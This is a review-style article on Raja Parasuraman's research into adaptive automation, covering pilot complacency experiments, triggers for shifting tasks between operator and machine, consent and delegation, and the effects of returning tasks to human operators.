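# Raja Parasuraman's research on adaptive automation

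## Why people miss the failures of automated systems

Adaptive automation shifts tasks between a person and a machine while the system is running. Raja Parasuraman (1950–2015), a cognitive scientist, helped develop its theory and ran some of the early experiments on it, many of them with simulated flying. The work grew out of a problem with ordinary automation. People assigned to watch a machine and step in if it fails often don't notice when it does.

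Parasuraman went to school in New Delhi and Mumbai, then earned a degree in electrical engineering from Imperial College London in 1972 and a doctorate in psychology from Aston University in Birmingham in 1976, according to Systems, Man & Cybernetics' *Raja's Life* (2015). He taught at the Catholic University of America in Washington from 1982 to 2004, then at George Mason University in Virginia until his death on March 22, 2015. George Mason University's *In Memoriam* (2015) lists his fields as human factors (how people interact with machines) and cognitive neuroscience. His doctoral research was on vigilance, the ability to keep watching for something that seldom happens. In his *Fellow Profile* for the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society, he credited much of his early interest in automation to conversations with the aviation researcher Earl Wiener, who visited him in Los Angeles in 1980.

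Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992), in *Theory and Design of Adaptive Automation in Aviation Systems*, a report for the US Navy, defined automation as a device that partly or fully performs a function the pilot used to perform. Most automation is static, meaning that its designers fix the division of work between operator and machine in advance. Adaptive automation changes that division during operation, in response to events or to the operator's performance or state. In their cockpit example, the pilot controls a process by hand while workload is moderate, and an automated subsystem takes over if workload peaks. Strictly, this is adaptive only if the system makes the switch; if the pilot makes it, the automation is called "adaptable".

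### Where the idea came from

Adaptive automation is older than Parasuraman's work on it. Inagaki (2003), in *Adaptive Automation*, traced the idea to papers that the engineer William Rouse published in 1976 and 1977. Rouse placed its origin in 1974, in a US Air Force-sponsored project at the University of Illinois on artificial intelligence in the cockpit. The investigators kept finding situations in which the pilot and the computer chose reasonable but conflicting courses of action. The usual guide for dividing work at the time was a 1951 list, edited by Paul Fitts, of what people do better (improvising, exercising judgment) and what machines do better (fast responses, repetitive routine). It was little help with tasks that either could do acceptably, so Rouse and the others asked why a task had to be assigned to only one of them.

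Parasuraman gave his own short history of the idea in Hancock, Jagacinski and colleagues' *Human-Automation Interaction Research* (2013). He started before Rouse, with the computer scientist J. C. R. Licklider in 1960, and then described Thomas Sheridan's 1978 model of supervisory control, in which a person runs a physical process through a computer. He listed Rouse, Peter Hancock and himself among several people who suggested in the 1980s that the division of work between people and machines should adapt to the demands of the moment. In the same article, Hancock gave Rouse more credit, calling him the first to address the question systematically at the level of behavior.

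According to Parasuraman, the field lacked experiments. The Navy funded them through a program called Adaptive Function Allocation for Intelligent Cockpits. He dated the program to 1980 but probably meant 1990, since the report he named as its basis is dated July 1990 on its inside pages (the Navy issued it two years later).

### What was wrong with static automation

By 1990, complaints about cockpit automation were familiar. Pilots lost track of what the system was doing, they worried about losing their manual skills, and some found that automation added to their workload. To explain the added workload, Parasuraman and colleagues quoted McDaniel, who wrote about fighter aircraft in 1988. A pilot who continuously watches an imperfect automated system can step in about a second after it malfunctions. A pilot who is busy with something else needs several seconds to notice the malfunction,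 identify it, and decide what to do. In many situations, that delay is long enough to lose the aircraft. So the pilot keeps watching, and the automation frees none of his attention.

That argument assumes the pilot knows he has to watch. A more serious worry was that a pilot might stop watching without deciding to, but there was little evidence about this, and it conflicted. Wickens and Kessel reported in 1981 that people who only watched a tracking task were slower to notice a sudden change in the controls than people who were also steering. They thought steering gave people a better mental picture of how the system behaved, partly through the feel of the controls. Fuld, Liu and Wickens found the opposite in 1987 with a task in which people assigned customers to one of three queues. Participants were better at spotting wrong assignments when they believed a computer had made them. But the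 "computer" was a replay of each participant's own earlier choices, so they may have been seeing their difficult mistakes for the second time.

Neither result is much evidence about someone who has to do two other tasks while the machine does a third, which is closer to a pilot's situation.

### The Multi-Attribute Task Battery

In *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (1992), Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues studied that position with the Multi-Attribute Task Battery, a computer flight simulation from NASA's Langley Research Center. The participant does three tasks at the same time, each in its own window on one screen.

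The first task is tracking, which stands in for steering. The participant uses a joystick to keep a drifting circular target in the center of its window. The score is the root mean square error, an average distance from the center that weights large errors more heavily. Fuel management takes more planning. The participant keeps the fuel in two main tanks at a set level by turning on pumps from several supply tanks. The pumps run at different rates, and occasionally one stops working for a minute.

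System monitoring uses four temperature and pressure gauges. Each pointer normally wobbles around the middle of its scale. At irregular intervals, a script shifts one pointer off center, creating a "malfunction" that somebody has to correct.

When the monitoring task is automated, the software usually handles malfunctions. If it detects one, a red warning light comes on and the software corrects the fault in four seconds, during which the participant's keys do nothing. If it misses one, which the experimenters defined as an automation failure, the green "OK" light stays on and only the pointer shows that something is wrong. The participant can fix the fault by pressing the key for that gauge. If nobody has pressed it within ten seconds of the start of the malfunction, the pointer goes back on its own and the failure counts as undetected.

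### The reliability experiment

Twenty-four adults aged 19 to 43 did the three tasks in four sessions, each of three ten-minute blocks. They steered and managed the fuel by hand throughout, while the software monitored the gauges. Every block contained sixteen malfunctions. The number of malfunctions the software caught, and whether that number ever changed, varied between participants.

| Software's reliability | Caught by the software, per block | Left to the participant, per block | Left to the participant, blocks 1–10 |
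| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Constant, 87.5% | 14 | 2 | 20 |
| Constant, 56.25% | 9 | 7 | 70 |
| Alternating every block | 14 or 9 | 2 or 7 | 45 |

The experimenters shut the software off for blocks 11 and 12 to imitate a catastrophic failure, so the participants had to find all sixteen malfunctions themselves.

The prediction came from the psychologist Ellen Langer, who had proposed that people form an attitude to a device when they first meet it and stop revising that attitude if the device keeps appearing in the same way. She called this a premature cognitive commitment. If she was right, people whose software never changed should form a view of it early and check it less and less, while people whose software kept getting better and worse should stay more open-minded and keep checking.

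The results matched the prediction. The two groups did not differ significantly in the first block, but they did in all eleven later blocks. The alternating group's detection rate passed 80% after the fourth block, while the constant group's stayed low. The constant group improved when the software was turned off, but still did not reach the alternating group's level.

Parasuraman and colleagues could rule out several simpler explanations for the alternating group's greater accuracy. Both groups had done about equally well when they monitored the gauges by hand in training. The alternating group did not respond more slowly, and its steering and fuel management were no worse. The number of failures did not explain the gap either. If more failures kept people more alert, the participants whose software had a constant reliability of 56.25%, who had 70 failures to find, should have done better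 than the alternating group, who had 45.

The subgroups with constant reliability of 87.5% and 56.25% did not differ significantly. Parasuraman and colleagues found this somewhat surprising and took it to mean that the level of reliability did not matter within that range. The evidence for this is weaker, because the experiment spread 24 people over the different schedules and had only two failures per block to score in the high-reliability condition. It could easily have missed a real difference.

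Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh published the study in a journal the following year as *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (1993). The paper covered 40 people in two experiments, with the same tasks, four half-hour sessions and contrast between constant and alternating reliability. The 24 people in the Navy report were almost certainly the participants in the first experiment, which would leave 16 for the second.

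The second experiment explains the most about the first. Participants had only the gauges to monitor, with no steering or fuel to manage, and they detected failures very efficiently whether or not the software's reliability was constant. So people missed failures when they had other tasks to do. The shifted pointers were easy enough to see, and constant reliability did not by itself make people inattentive.

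These results suggested that people miss failures partly because the automation's performance stays the same. No one would make a cockpit system worse every ten minutes to keep pilots alert, but there are other ways to add variation, such as giving the task back to the operator for a while.

### Failures that almost never happen

An obvious objection is that no pilot would fly with equipment this unreliable. Even the better software left 20 malfunctions in 100 minutes for the person to find, whereas real cockpit systems very rarely fail. Behavior toward a machine that everyone can see is unreliable may be a poor guide to behavior toward one that nearly always works. Parasuraman and colleagues suspected that complacency could limit performance even with automation that was between 99% and 100% reliable, but they had not yet shown this.

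Robert Molloy and Parasuraman moved closer to real conditions in *Monitoring an Automated System for a Single Failure* (1996), which dealt with automation that fails only once. This design avoids unrealistically frequent failures, but each participant can only detect or miss the one failure, so measuring a detection rate precisely takes many participants.

### Whether to call it complacency

Parasuraman's group called this complacency, a term they took from aviation. The coding manual for NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System, which collects incident reports, defines it as self-satisfaction that can lead to a lack of vigilance, based on "an unjustified assumption of satisfactory system state". Although this definition describes a state of mind, the experiments counted key presses.

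Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki objected to inferring complacency from missed failures. Someone with three tasks can look at only one window at a time, and a malfunction lasts ten seconds. Even a person who divides their attention as well as possible will sometimes be looking at the fuel tanks when a pointer shifts and shifts back. A missed failure therefore shows complacency only if the person was also checking the gauges less often than they should have. Moray and Inagaki also disliked the term's moral tone. In a passage from 2000 quoted in Aerossurance's *Complacency*, they wrote that to call behavior complacent is "to blame the operator for failure to detect signals" when the fault may lie in poor system design.

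The reliability experiment gives them some support. The green light stayed on during every automation failure, which is poor design by most standards. The experimenters told participants that the software was imperfect and that they had to supervise it, but also told them to focus on steering and fuel because the software would handle the gauges. Participants who mostly ignored the gauges were therefore following at least part of their instructions.

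The alternating group, however, had the same light and the same instructions, caught far more failures, and did not do measurably worse on the other two tasks. The constant group was therefore probably not dividing its attention as well as possible. This evidence is indirect, because a key press does not show where someone was looking.

Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey returned to the question in a review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010). They kept the term "complacency" but explained it through attention, arguing that it occurs when operators have several tasks at once and the manual ones compete with the automated one for their attention. This explanation fits the 1993 finding that the effect vanished when the gauges were the only task, and it puts much less blame on the operator. It does not fully answer the objection, because the operator may have been right to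 attend to the manual tasks.

That requires working out how often a sensible operator would check. *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* attempts this for a flight simulation with one automated task. In the model, the best checking strategy is the same however reliable the automation is. By that standard, participants in earlier experiments who had constant, highly reliable automation divided their attention in a way that incurred larger penalties. This is the kind of evidence Moray and Inagaki had asked for, and it favors Parasuraman, though the result depends on the penalties the modelers chose.

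## The 1992 report on when tasks should change hands and who decides

Designers of automation that changes during a flight have to choose what triggers the change and who has the final say. Parasuraman and colleagues examined both choices in their 1992 Navy report. They had very few experiments to draw on, and they warned that design guidance still rested mostly on "armchair" analysis and on opinions formed by using older automated systems.

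### Four triggers

Parasuraman and his colleagues described four kinds of trigger: events, measured workload, physiological signals and models of the pilot. An invented example shows how they differ. A pilot is flying a fighter low over hills toward a target. She is watching the terrain and listening to new orders on the radio when a missile battery's radar detects the aircraft. The onboard software can run the defenses, such as jammers and decoys, if a trigger switches it on.

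A critical-event trigger follows rules that planners write before the mission. A rule might have the software take over the defenses whenever a missile radar detects the aircraft within a certain range. In the example, the software would act at once. Michael Barnes, who co-wrote the report, had described three versions of this logic with a colleague, Grossman, in 1985. Emergency logic carries out the defense without involving the pilot. Executive logic prepares the defense and leaves the final decision to her. Automated display logic takes over the less important information on her displays so she can concentrate on the missile. The Navy's Aegis warships already had similar modes. In one, the system prepared a missile and an operator pressed the fire button. In another, for attacks too fast for people to answer, the system defended the ship by itself.

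Rules like these are fairly easy to build and can follow military tactics closely, but they don't depend on how the pilot is doing. The software takes over the defenses even if she is coping well, and she gets no help if something outside the rules overwhelms her. Rules can also interact in unforeseen ways. The Aegis designers kept theirs few and simple so that mission planners could understand the consequences.

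Triggers based on measured workload respond to the individual operator. In 1977, Rouse proposed estimating the operator's load from moment to moment and moving tasks to keep it near an optimum. The most reliable estimates came from giving people a small extra task, such as reacting to a signal, and measuring how much their responses suffered. In the example, the software takes over the defenses only if the pilot's responses get worse, not when the radar detects the aircraft, so a very skilled pilot might keep control of them throughout.

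The measure has to be sensitive enough to pick up brief changes in load. It also has to be diagnostic, meaning that it shows which capacity is overloaded. The pilot is using her eyes for both the terrain and the threat display, and may have no trouble with the radio. If the software detected only that her workload was high, it might take over the radio, which would not relieve her eyes. Parasuraman and colleagues thought researchers had made considerable progress on sensitivity and less on diagnosis. Performance measures can also be too slow. Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo (2007), in *Adaptive Automation for Human-Robot Teaming in Future Command and Control Systems*, put their lag at tens of seconds to many minutes, and the missile could arrive in that time.

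Physiological signals can be faster than behavioral measures, and they don't require the pilot to do anything. A pilot who sits still while deciding whether to turn back gives a system almost no behavior to measure, but her brain and heart still produce signals. Parasuraman and colleagues thought two brief electrical responses in the brain, the P300 and the N100, had the most support. The P300 reflects how much capacity a person gives to perceiving and thinking about an event, but not the work of responding to it. The N100 reflects attention at an earlier stage. Variation in heart rate, particularly the slow component that repeats about every ten seconds, is easier to record but may be less diagnostic, because several sources of load can affect it.

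These signals are hard to interpret. A reaction time of 200 milliseconds is fast in almost any setting, but a P300 of 15 microvolts can't be interpreted without knowing the recording conditions. Engineers would also have to get clean recordings of single events in a noisy cockpit, and pilots would have to tolerate the sensors. Parasuraman and colleagues thought the method needed much more development before anyone could seriously consider it for aircraft, though later laboratory systems used such signals.

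Software can also act on predictions from a model of the pilot. Given the flight plan and a list of tasks, a model might predict that the low-level leg will demand too much of her vision if a threat appears. The software could then take over the defenses before any radar detects the aircraft. Other models infer intentions by comparing the pilot's actions with stored scripts, so a hard turn away from the battery might count as the start of an escape. Designers can do much of this work in advance, without attaching sensors to the pilot. But the accuracy of the predictions depends on the theory behind the model, and prediction is difficult in combat because the enemy is trying to be unpredictable. Parasuraman and colleagues suggested combining methods, such as critical events and measurement, to offset their weaknesses.

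### Two theories of overload

Different models of the pilot lead to different advice about what to automate. In Christopher Wickens's multiple-resource theory, people have several separate, limited capacities, such as those for seeing and hearing, or for verbal and spatial material. Two tasks interfere when they draw on the same capacity and together need more of it than the person has. The software should therefore take over one of the competing tasks, which in the example is monitoring either the terrain display or the threat display.

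Tim Shallice's 1982 account gives more weight to practice. Well-learned actions run as routines, which he called schemas, and a fast automatic process settles most conflicts between them. A slower supervisory system with limited capacity handles planning, danger and unfamiliar situations. On this view, two demanding tasks need not interfere with each other, because with enough training a person may build a larger schema that coordinates both.

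The theories also differ about what happens when the pilot gets a task back. Resource theory gives no reason to expect her performance to drop if the total demand is within her capacity, but on Shallice's account it could drop for two reasons. After a very long automated spell, she may need time to retrieve the schema that coordinated her tasks. If the software switches rapidly back and forth, she may never form that schema properly. If so, an adaptive system would have to control the time between changes as well as the workload. Parasuraman's group soon looked for such losses with ten-minute spells of automation and found none.

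### The problem of consent

Parasuraman and colleagues ended the report with a list of design questions and their preliminary answers. They favored adaptive automation over static automation, with the timing of changes set by measuring or modeling the pilot, alone or in combination with rules prepared beforehand. They preferred that the adaptive system do the adapting, with or without input from the pilot, rather than the designer, the pilot or the command network.

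Under the 1992 report's principles, the pilot should stay "in charge", always know what the automation is doing, and consent to its actions wherever possible. The main exception was for emergencies in which failing to act would have immediate, dire consequences. The report also advised designers to work out what the pilot needs to know and control before looking at what the technology can do, and to make the rules clear enough for the pilot to anticipate changes. It recommended optimizing workload rather than minimizing it, because a pilot with too little to do may become bored or complacent.

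These recommendations conflict. An adaptive system is supposed to help when the pilot is overloaded, which is when she is least able to read a message, judge the proposal and answer it. Parasuraman and colleagues acknowledged that requiring consent would affect workload, but they did not resolve the conflict.

In 1988, Rouse argued for letting the computer decide when tasks should change hands, in a passage that Inagaki quoted. He reasoned that someone with enough spare capacity to instruct and monitor an aid could probably do the task with little or no help. If he was right, an aid that waits for instructions will tend to be used when it isn't needed.

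One argument for letting the pilot decide is that the software can misjudge a situation. Inagaki pointed out that a pilot who knows this may have to watch its decisions on top of everything else. Charles Billings and David Woods also warned in 1994 that people might not be able to predict what an adaptive system would do. An unexpected change could damage the pilot's situation awareness, her up-to-date grasp of what is happening around her and in the aircraft. Pilots also have to be willing to use the system, and some ridiculed the idea when Rouse's group first described it to them in 1974–75.

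The software can also announce an action and carry it out unless the pilot objects. Inagaki described a system for combat aircraft that warns the pilot to pull up and takes control only if the pilot does not respond. In 2001, he and two colleagues simulated an emergency at a nuclear power plant under three arrangements: the computer needed approval, the operator had a limited time to veto, or the computer acted and then informed the operator. The veto gave the shortest expected time to finish the procedure, and acting first gave the lowest mental workload. No human operators took part, and the program calculated workload from Wickens's theory, so the workload result depends on the accuracy of that theory.

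### The Navy's follow-on

*The Adaptive Function Allocation for Intelligent Cockpits (AFAIC) Program* (Morrison, 1993) collected seven papers from the Navy's research program. In one of them, Morrison and two colleagues offered thirteen guidelines based on experiments. Several concerned which tasks to automate. For example, automating a task that requires the operator to keep track of past events is likely to lead to poor monitoring. Splitting a simple monitoring task between person and machine increased workload, perhaps because the operator had to spot each fault and then work out whose job it was.

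One guideline said designers could assume "implicit" consent, instead of asking for it, when the software takes over hard, unrewarding tasks, because pilots prefer easy and rewarding ones. That seems too generous, since a pilot may want to keep a hard task that the mission depends on.

The same collection included some of the first direct evidence on who should decide. Brian Hilburn, Robert Molloy, Dick Wong and Parasuraman used the Multi-Attribute Task Battery, in which participants always handled the gauges and fuel manually. Participants did four 20-minute sessions. In two, they could hand the steering to perfectly reliable automation for two minutes at a time, while in the other two the computer made the switch after a warning on the screen. To keep the number and timing of switches equal, the experimenters replayed one participant's choices as the computer's schedule for another.

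Participants switched three to ten times per session. In preliminary results, automation slightly worsened overall performance in both conditions, but less so when the participant decided. Performance was also worse with more switches, which fits Shallice's account. But when participants decided, those who were already struggling may have asked for automation more often.

The experiment compared participants' own timing with the timing of a computer that followed somebody else's schedule and took no account of how its own participant was doing. A good adaptive trigger ought to do better than that, so the result is weaker evidence for operator control than it looks. In a further experiment, the group let some participants refuse when the computer tried to return a task to them. Initial results showed no clear advantage for having the choice.

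Harris, Hancock and Arthur found evidence for the other side. Eight students worked on a similar set of tasks for 100 minutes and could automate the steering during two 20-minute periods. Average use fell from 280 seconds in the first period to 168 in the second, although people varied so much that the difference was not statistically significant. Average fuel error more than doubled, from 522 to 1,178 gallons. In the first period, the students with the largest fuel errors used the automation more than the others, but in the second, when they were tired, those with the largest errors seldom used it.

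Eight people are too few to support a firm conclusion, but those who most needed help did not ask for it, as Rouse's argument would predict. Harris and his colleagues concluded that a system should start the automation itself when pilots become fatigued. According to Inagaki, they also found in 1994 that letting the operator decide could be less beneficial when workload changed abruptly.

### Delegating to the machine

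In later work with Christopher Miller, Parasuraman tried to make deciding less work for the operator. In *Designing for flexible interaction between humans and automation*, Miller and Parasuraman (2007) modeled their approach on how supervisors delegate work to people. A supervisor can assign a whole job in a few words, or spell out particular steps, because both sides know what the job involves. To delegate to a machine in this way, the operator and the machine need a shared breakdown of tasks and subtasks. Miller and Parasuraman compared this to a sports team's playbook. The operator calls a play and adds detail where it matters, and the software works out the rest. They described a prototype for planning drone missions.

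Delegation is a form of adaptable automation because the operator makes the changes. It can also let the operator decide at a less busy time. Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo recommended letting soldiers who supervise robots specify before a mission when the software should take over, as an existing aid already let Army helicopter pilots do. The 1992 report similarly suggested that pilots tailor the rules for critical events before takeoff. Rules set in advance take no effort to agree on at busy moments, but they cover only the situations that someone anticipated.

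Parasuraman, Galster and colleagues (2005), in *A flexible delegation-type interface enhances system performance in human supervision*, tested a simple playbook in three experiments with RoboFlag, a simulated game of capture the flag. Each participant supervised up to eight robots against an equal number of opponents. Depending on the interface, participants could call automated plays, steer robots by setting points on their route, or both.

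In the first experiment, the delegation interface made missions faster and more successful when the opponent switched unpredictably between attack and defense. In the second, people performed best when they could use both plays and manual control, although they reported a slightly higher workload. The third compared eight interfaces, which differed in how detailed the instructions could be and whether a play applied to one robot or several. The flexible interfaces were better with four robots but not with eight robots.

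That last result is a problem for delegation, because a system that helps with four robots but not with eight stops helping when the workload rises. The experiments also compared delegation only with more restricted interfaces, so they cannot show whether it is better than a system that adapts by itself. Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo described a trade-off in which letting the system start the automation makes it less predictable, but leaving that to the user adds work. They wanted systems, at least initially, to ask permission or to give notice and proceed unless overridden, though certain safety responses could go ahead without permission.

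### Adaptive and adaptable automation compared

Kidwell, Calhoun, Ruff and Parasuraman compared adaptive and adaptable automation directly in 2012, in an experiment that Ruff and Calhoun (2013) summarized in *Human Supervision of Multiple Autonomous Vehicles*. Participants supervised several simulated drones under both arrangements. In the adaptive one, the software changed the level of automation on an image-analysis task based on how well the participant was performing. In the adaptable one, participants could change that level themselves at any time.

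People were slightly better at a separate task, noticing changes, when they controlled the automation. Ruff and Calhoun suggested that delegating may have kept them more alert. But people also took slightly longer over the images when they were in control, as one would expect if managing the automation takes time.

Highly extraverted participants tended to choose the highest level of automation, at which the software acted on its recommendation unless they vetoed it, while less extraverted participants chose a middle level that required their consent. A single rule about consent may therefore suit many operators badly.

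How well adaptive automation does in such a comparison depends on its trigger, and there is reason to doubt this one. In *Adaptive Automation for Multiple Aerial Vehicle Supervisory Control*, Ruff, Calhoun and colleagues (2013) tested 24 people in two groups. The level of automation changed with performance for one group and with the passage of time for the other. The groups did not differ significantly. With so few people, the experiment could have missed a modest benefit, but it gives no sign that responding to performance helped. The trigger used in 2012 may therefore have been little better than a timer, and a better one might have beaten operator control.

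Li, Sarter and colleagues (2013), in *Supporting Human-Automation Collaboration Through Dynamic Function Allocation*, tested a mixed approach on a simulated robotic arm. The system adapted by default, but operators could override it when they wanted to and had time. In routine scenarios, this improved performance and reduced workload, and operators preferred it to both the fixed and the purely adaptive versions. But Li and colleagues attributed the benefits mainly to operators choosing high levels of automation too often, which left them monitoring the machine.

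## Returning a task to the operator for a short time

Giving a task back to the operator for a few minutes, which Parasuraman called adaptive task allocation, might vary the routine enough to keep operators checking the automation. If Shallice was right, it might also hurt their performance when they take the task back. In its first experiment on switching, the group looked for both benefits and drawbacks.

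### Switching every ten minutes

Parasuraman and colleagues tested 24 people aged 18 to 29, most of them students at the Catholic University of America, on the steering, gauge and fuel tasks of the Multi-Attribute Task Battery. In each 30-minute session, participants did all three tasks by hand for the first and last ten minutes. For the middle ten minutes, six people had the steering automated, six the gauges and six the fuel. The other six had no automation and did an unrelated reaction-time task instead. Each person completed four sessions over two days.

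The experimenters imitated the output of an adaptive system by switching on a timer, without choosing a trigger for it. The results are therefore about the effects of switching and cannot show when a system should switch.

Real automation needs supervision, so the software made four small errors in each automated period rather than simply removing a task and leaving participants more time for the others. It let the steering target drift, took ten seconds instead of four to correct a gauge, or left a failed pump off for 90 seconds instead of 60. Participants kept a mental count of the errors, and the experimenters asked for it after some sessions. Participants reported 50% of the errors in steering, 40% in the gauges and 25% in fuel management.

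Two Navy reports describe this experiment, a short one by Parasuraman and colleagues and a longer one dated October 1991. Both give the same group sizes, supervision percentages and test statistic for steering, so the 24 people are almost certainly the same and the reports count as one experiment.

Automating one task improved performance on the others. These are the averages over all four sessions in the longer report:

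| Measure | All three tasks by hand | One of the other tasks automated | Improvement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Steering error (pixels) | 124.3 | 104.5 | 16% |
| Time to respond to a gauge (seconds) | 3.57 | 2.89 | 19% |
| Gauge malfunctions detected | 86% | 93% | 8% |
| Fuel error (gallons) | 403 | 373 | 7% |

Steering improved by a statistically significant amount. Fuel management also improved, but not significantly. The gauge results were borderline, significant in one report but not in the other. Some benefit was to be expected, because Parasuraman and colleagues had already found, in a study of eight people, that performance on each task declined as participants took on a second and a third.

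Automating the fuel task helped the most. According to a later summary in Morrison's 1993 collection, it raised performance on the other two tasks by about 0.5 standard deviations, compared with about 0.3 for automating either steering or the gauges. Fuel was also the task that people supervised worst. They may therefore have done better on the other tasks partly because they weren't watching the fuel task, although the experimenters thought the fuel slips were just harder to see.

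The benefit shrank with practice and was reliable only in the first session. Over the four sessions, people kept improving at the tasks by hand but improved little or not at all with automation. This may be partly because they were detecting nearly all the gauge malfunctions by the third session, which left little room to improve, though their response times could still have fallen. Parasuraman and colleagues suspected that practicing the tasks by hand had not taught people how to supervise automation.

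Participants had only five minutes of practice before the first session, and the automated period always followed a manual one, so some of the apparent early benefit may have been ordinary learning. Learning probably does not explain all of it, because steering error was only about 6% lower in the second manual period than in the first.

The experimenters found no significant drop in performance when participants took the task back. Steering, fuel management and response times were slightly better than before the automated period, and detection of gauge malfunctions was slightly worse. This is some evidence against the loss that Shallice's theory predicts, but learning could have hidden a small one. The scores were also ten-minute averages. A few seconds of fumbling after a pilot got the controls back would hardly affect such an average, but could matter a great deal in an aircraft.

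### Returning the gauges once

Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996), in *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems*, examined whether people catch failures better after a short return to manual control. Participants steered and managed the fuel by hand throughout three 30-minute sessions. Software monitored the gauges imperfectly, as in the reliability experiment, but some participants took over this task for ten minutes in the middle of the second session.

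| Time on task | Control | Model-based | Performance-based |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First 40 minutes | Gauges automated | Gauges automated | Gauges automated |
| Next 10 minutes | Gauges automated | Gauges by hand | Gauges by hand only for those below a threshold |
| Last 40 minutes | Gauges automated | Gauges automated | Gauges automated |

The "model" in the model-based condition was the expectation, based on earlier results, that people would be monitoring poorly by then. Everyone in that group got the gauges back at the same time, regardless of performance. In the performance-based group, the change depended on how many failures each person had detected so far.

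All the groups detected few failures in the first 40 minutes. After the ten minutes of manual control, both adaptive groups detected significantly more.

Three years earlier, in Morrison's collection, Parasuraman, Mouloua, Molloy and Hilburn had described an experiment with the same timetable and the same three conditions. It was probably the same experiment, although the 1996 paper mentions more than one control group and may include extra participants. The earlier account covers 18 non-pilots. They detected about 35% of failures before the change, and the two adaptive groups averaged about 62% after it.

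Another paper in that collection, by Hilburn and colleagues, summarizes what appears to be the same study but reports four sessions instead of three. In the first ten minutes after the gauges went back to the software, the adaptive groups detected about 60% of failures and the control group roughly 30%. The gap narrowed over the remaining blocks.

Doubling the detection rate is a large effect for ten minutes of work. But the adaptive groups still missed almost 40% of failures, while non-pilots in the research group's earlier work detected more than 75% of malfunctions when monitoring the gauges by hand. If the 18 participants were divided equally, each group had only six people, so the size of the effect is uncertain. The 90-minute timetable was also too short to show a benefit lasting more than 40 minutes.

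Returning the task also means that, for ten minutes, the operator loses whatever help the automation was giving with the other tasks. The switching experiment suggests that this loss is greater for beginners than for people with practice, since the automation reliably helped only in the first session.

### Whether the choice of trigger mattered

Parasuraman and colleagues found about the same improvement in the model-based and performance-based groups. They suggested choosing between the methods on other grounds, such as workload or pilots' preferences, but this suggestion relies too heavily on the comparison.

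According to Hilburn and colleagues, people in the performance-based group got the gauges back if they had detected fewer than 57% of failures. The average at that point was about 35%, so most of them probably fell below the threshold, but neither of the 1993 papers reports how many did. If everyone in the group did, the two groups received exactly the same treatment, and their similar results show only that it worked about equally well in both.

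If a few people did stay above the threshold, they would have kept the automation because they were already good at monitoring it, and their scores would have skewed the comparison by raising the group's average afterward. A fair test would need plenty of people on each side of the threshold and would randomly assign the good monitors to get the gauges back or not. That would show whether returning the task helps people who are already doing well, has no effect, or just adds to their workload.

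The group used the 57% threshold again in the experiment that let some participants refuse to take the gauges back. One of the three arrangements was a model-based return for everybody, so the experiment could again test whether performance-based switching was better. Initial results from an unfinished analysis showed improvements that lasted several blocks, but no advantage for performance-based switching.

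### Pilots and repeated returns

Experienced pilots also became worse at finding malfunctions when the gauges were automated, though less so than other people. In a comparison reported in Morrison's collection, eight pilots detected about 70% of malfunctions when they did the task manually and about 55% of the ones the software missed when it was automated. Pilots who had one model-based return of the task did significantly better afterward than pilots whose gauges stayed automated. This makes it less likely that the effect comes only from students learning an unfamiliar simulation.

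Because the benefit faded, a further experiment with non-pilots tested returning the task more than once. One group got the gauges back in the fifth ten-minute block and again in the eighth, after only 20 minutes of renewed automation. Detection improved after the returns and was significantly better overall than before the first return.

Parasuraman and his co-authors concluded that repeated returns can sustain the benefit over prolonged periods, and that designers could set the interval between returns according to how good the monitoring has to be. They also raised the prospect of eliminating the problem indefinitely, but two returns are not enough to support that. Because the control group had no returns, the experiment does not show how much the second return added to the first. People might also get used to regular returns, as they got used to steady automation.

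### How long each spell should last

Parasuraman and colleagues distinguished two patterns of switching. In short-cycle automation, a task moves frequently between the operator and the software. In long-cycle automation, the software does the task for a long time, the operator does it briefly, and then the software resumes it for another long spell. They called ten-minute switches short and 40-minute spells long, but a suitable length depends on the task.

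Operators' monitoring gets worse when a spell of automation lasts too long, and in the group's experiments the decline was apparent after about 20 minutes. The experiment with two-minute spells of automated steering suggested that spells may also be too short. Ten-minute spells caused no measurable harm. Hilburn and colleagues concluded from results like these that very short or very long cycles can limit the benefits of adaptive automation.

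None of these experiments isolated the effect of cycle length. The two-minute spells involved perfectly reliable steering, the long ones involved unreliable gauge monitoring, and the outcomes also differed. To find the best interval, an experiment would have to vary the interval while automating the same task with the same reliability.

Morrison and two colleagues turned the long-cycle results into general advice for designers. They wrote that periodically suspending automation could improve monitoring for any type of task, with larger gains for tasks such as fuel management, where the right action depends on earlier events. They cited the same technical report that Hilburn and colleagues cited for the single-return experiment. But the experimenters' own two accounts of that experiment describe automating only the gauges, so much less evidence supports the advice about other tasks than the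 advice about monitoring gauges.

### Why a return might help

Doing the task by hand may refresh participants' understanding of it. After 40 minutes of glancing at gauges that the software mostly handles, ten minutes of correcting them could remind participants how a pointer moves when something is wrong. The change may also break the monotony. Or, because participants must handle every malfunction themselves during manual control, they may conclude that malfunctions are common and start checking more often.

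The 1996 design cannot separate these explanations, because all three applied to the adaptive groups and none applied to the control group. The switching experiment had a control group that spent the middle ten minutes on an unrelated task. A similar group in 1996 would have shown whether a change of activity was enough. Another group could have kept the automation while it missed nearly every malfunction for ten minutes, which would have exposed operators to the extra malfunctions without formally returning the task to them.

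The timetable gives some evidence that rest alone does not explain the improvement. Detection was still low over the first 40 minutes, although they ran from the first session into the second, and the control group did not catch up with the others in a third session. If participants had breaks between sessions, as they did in the switching experiment, those breaks did not improve detection as ten minutes of manual monitoring did. A change in the work might still have helped.

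In the reliability experiment, the people with the most failures to find were not the best at finding them, which is evidence against the idea that more malfunctions are enough to improve detection. But people who miss most failures may not know how many there were, whereas someone monitoring by hand notices and corrects most malfunctions. The explanation still holds if the effect depends on the malfunctions a person notices.

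In the same experiment, alternating the software's reliability improved detection without returning a task to the operator. This suggests that manual practice isn't necessary for the improvement, though it could still add to it. Part of the benefit of returning a task may come from learning that the automation's behavior can change.

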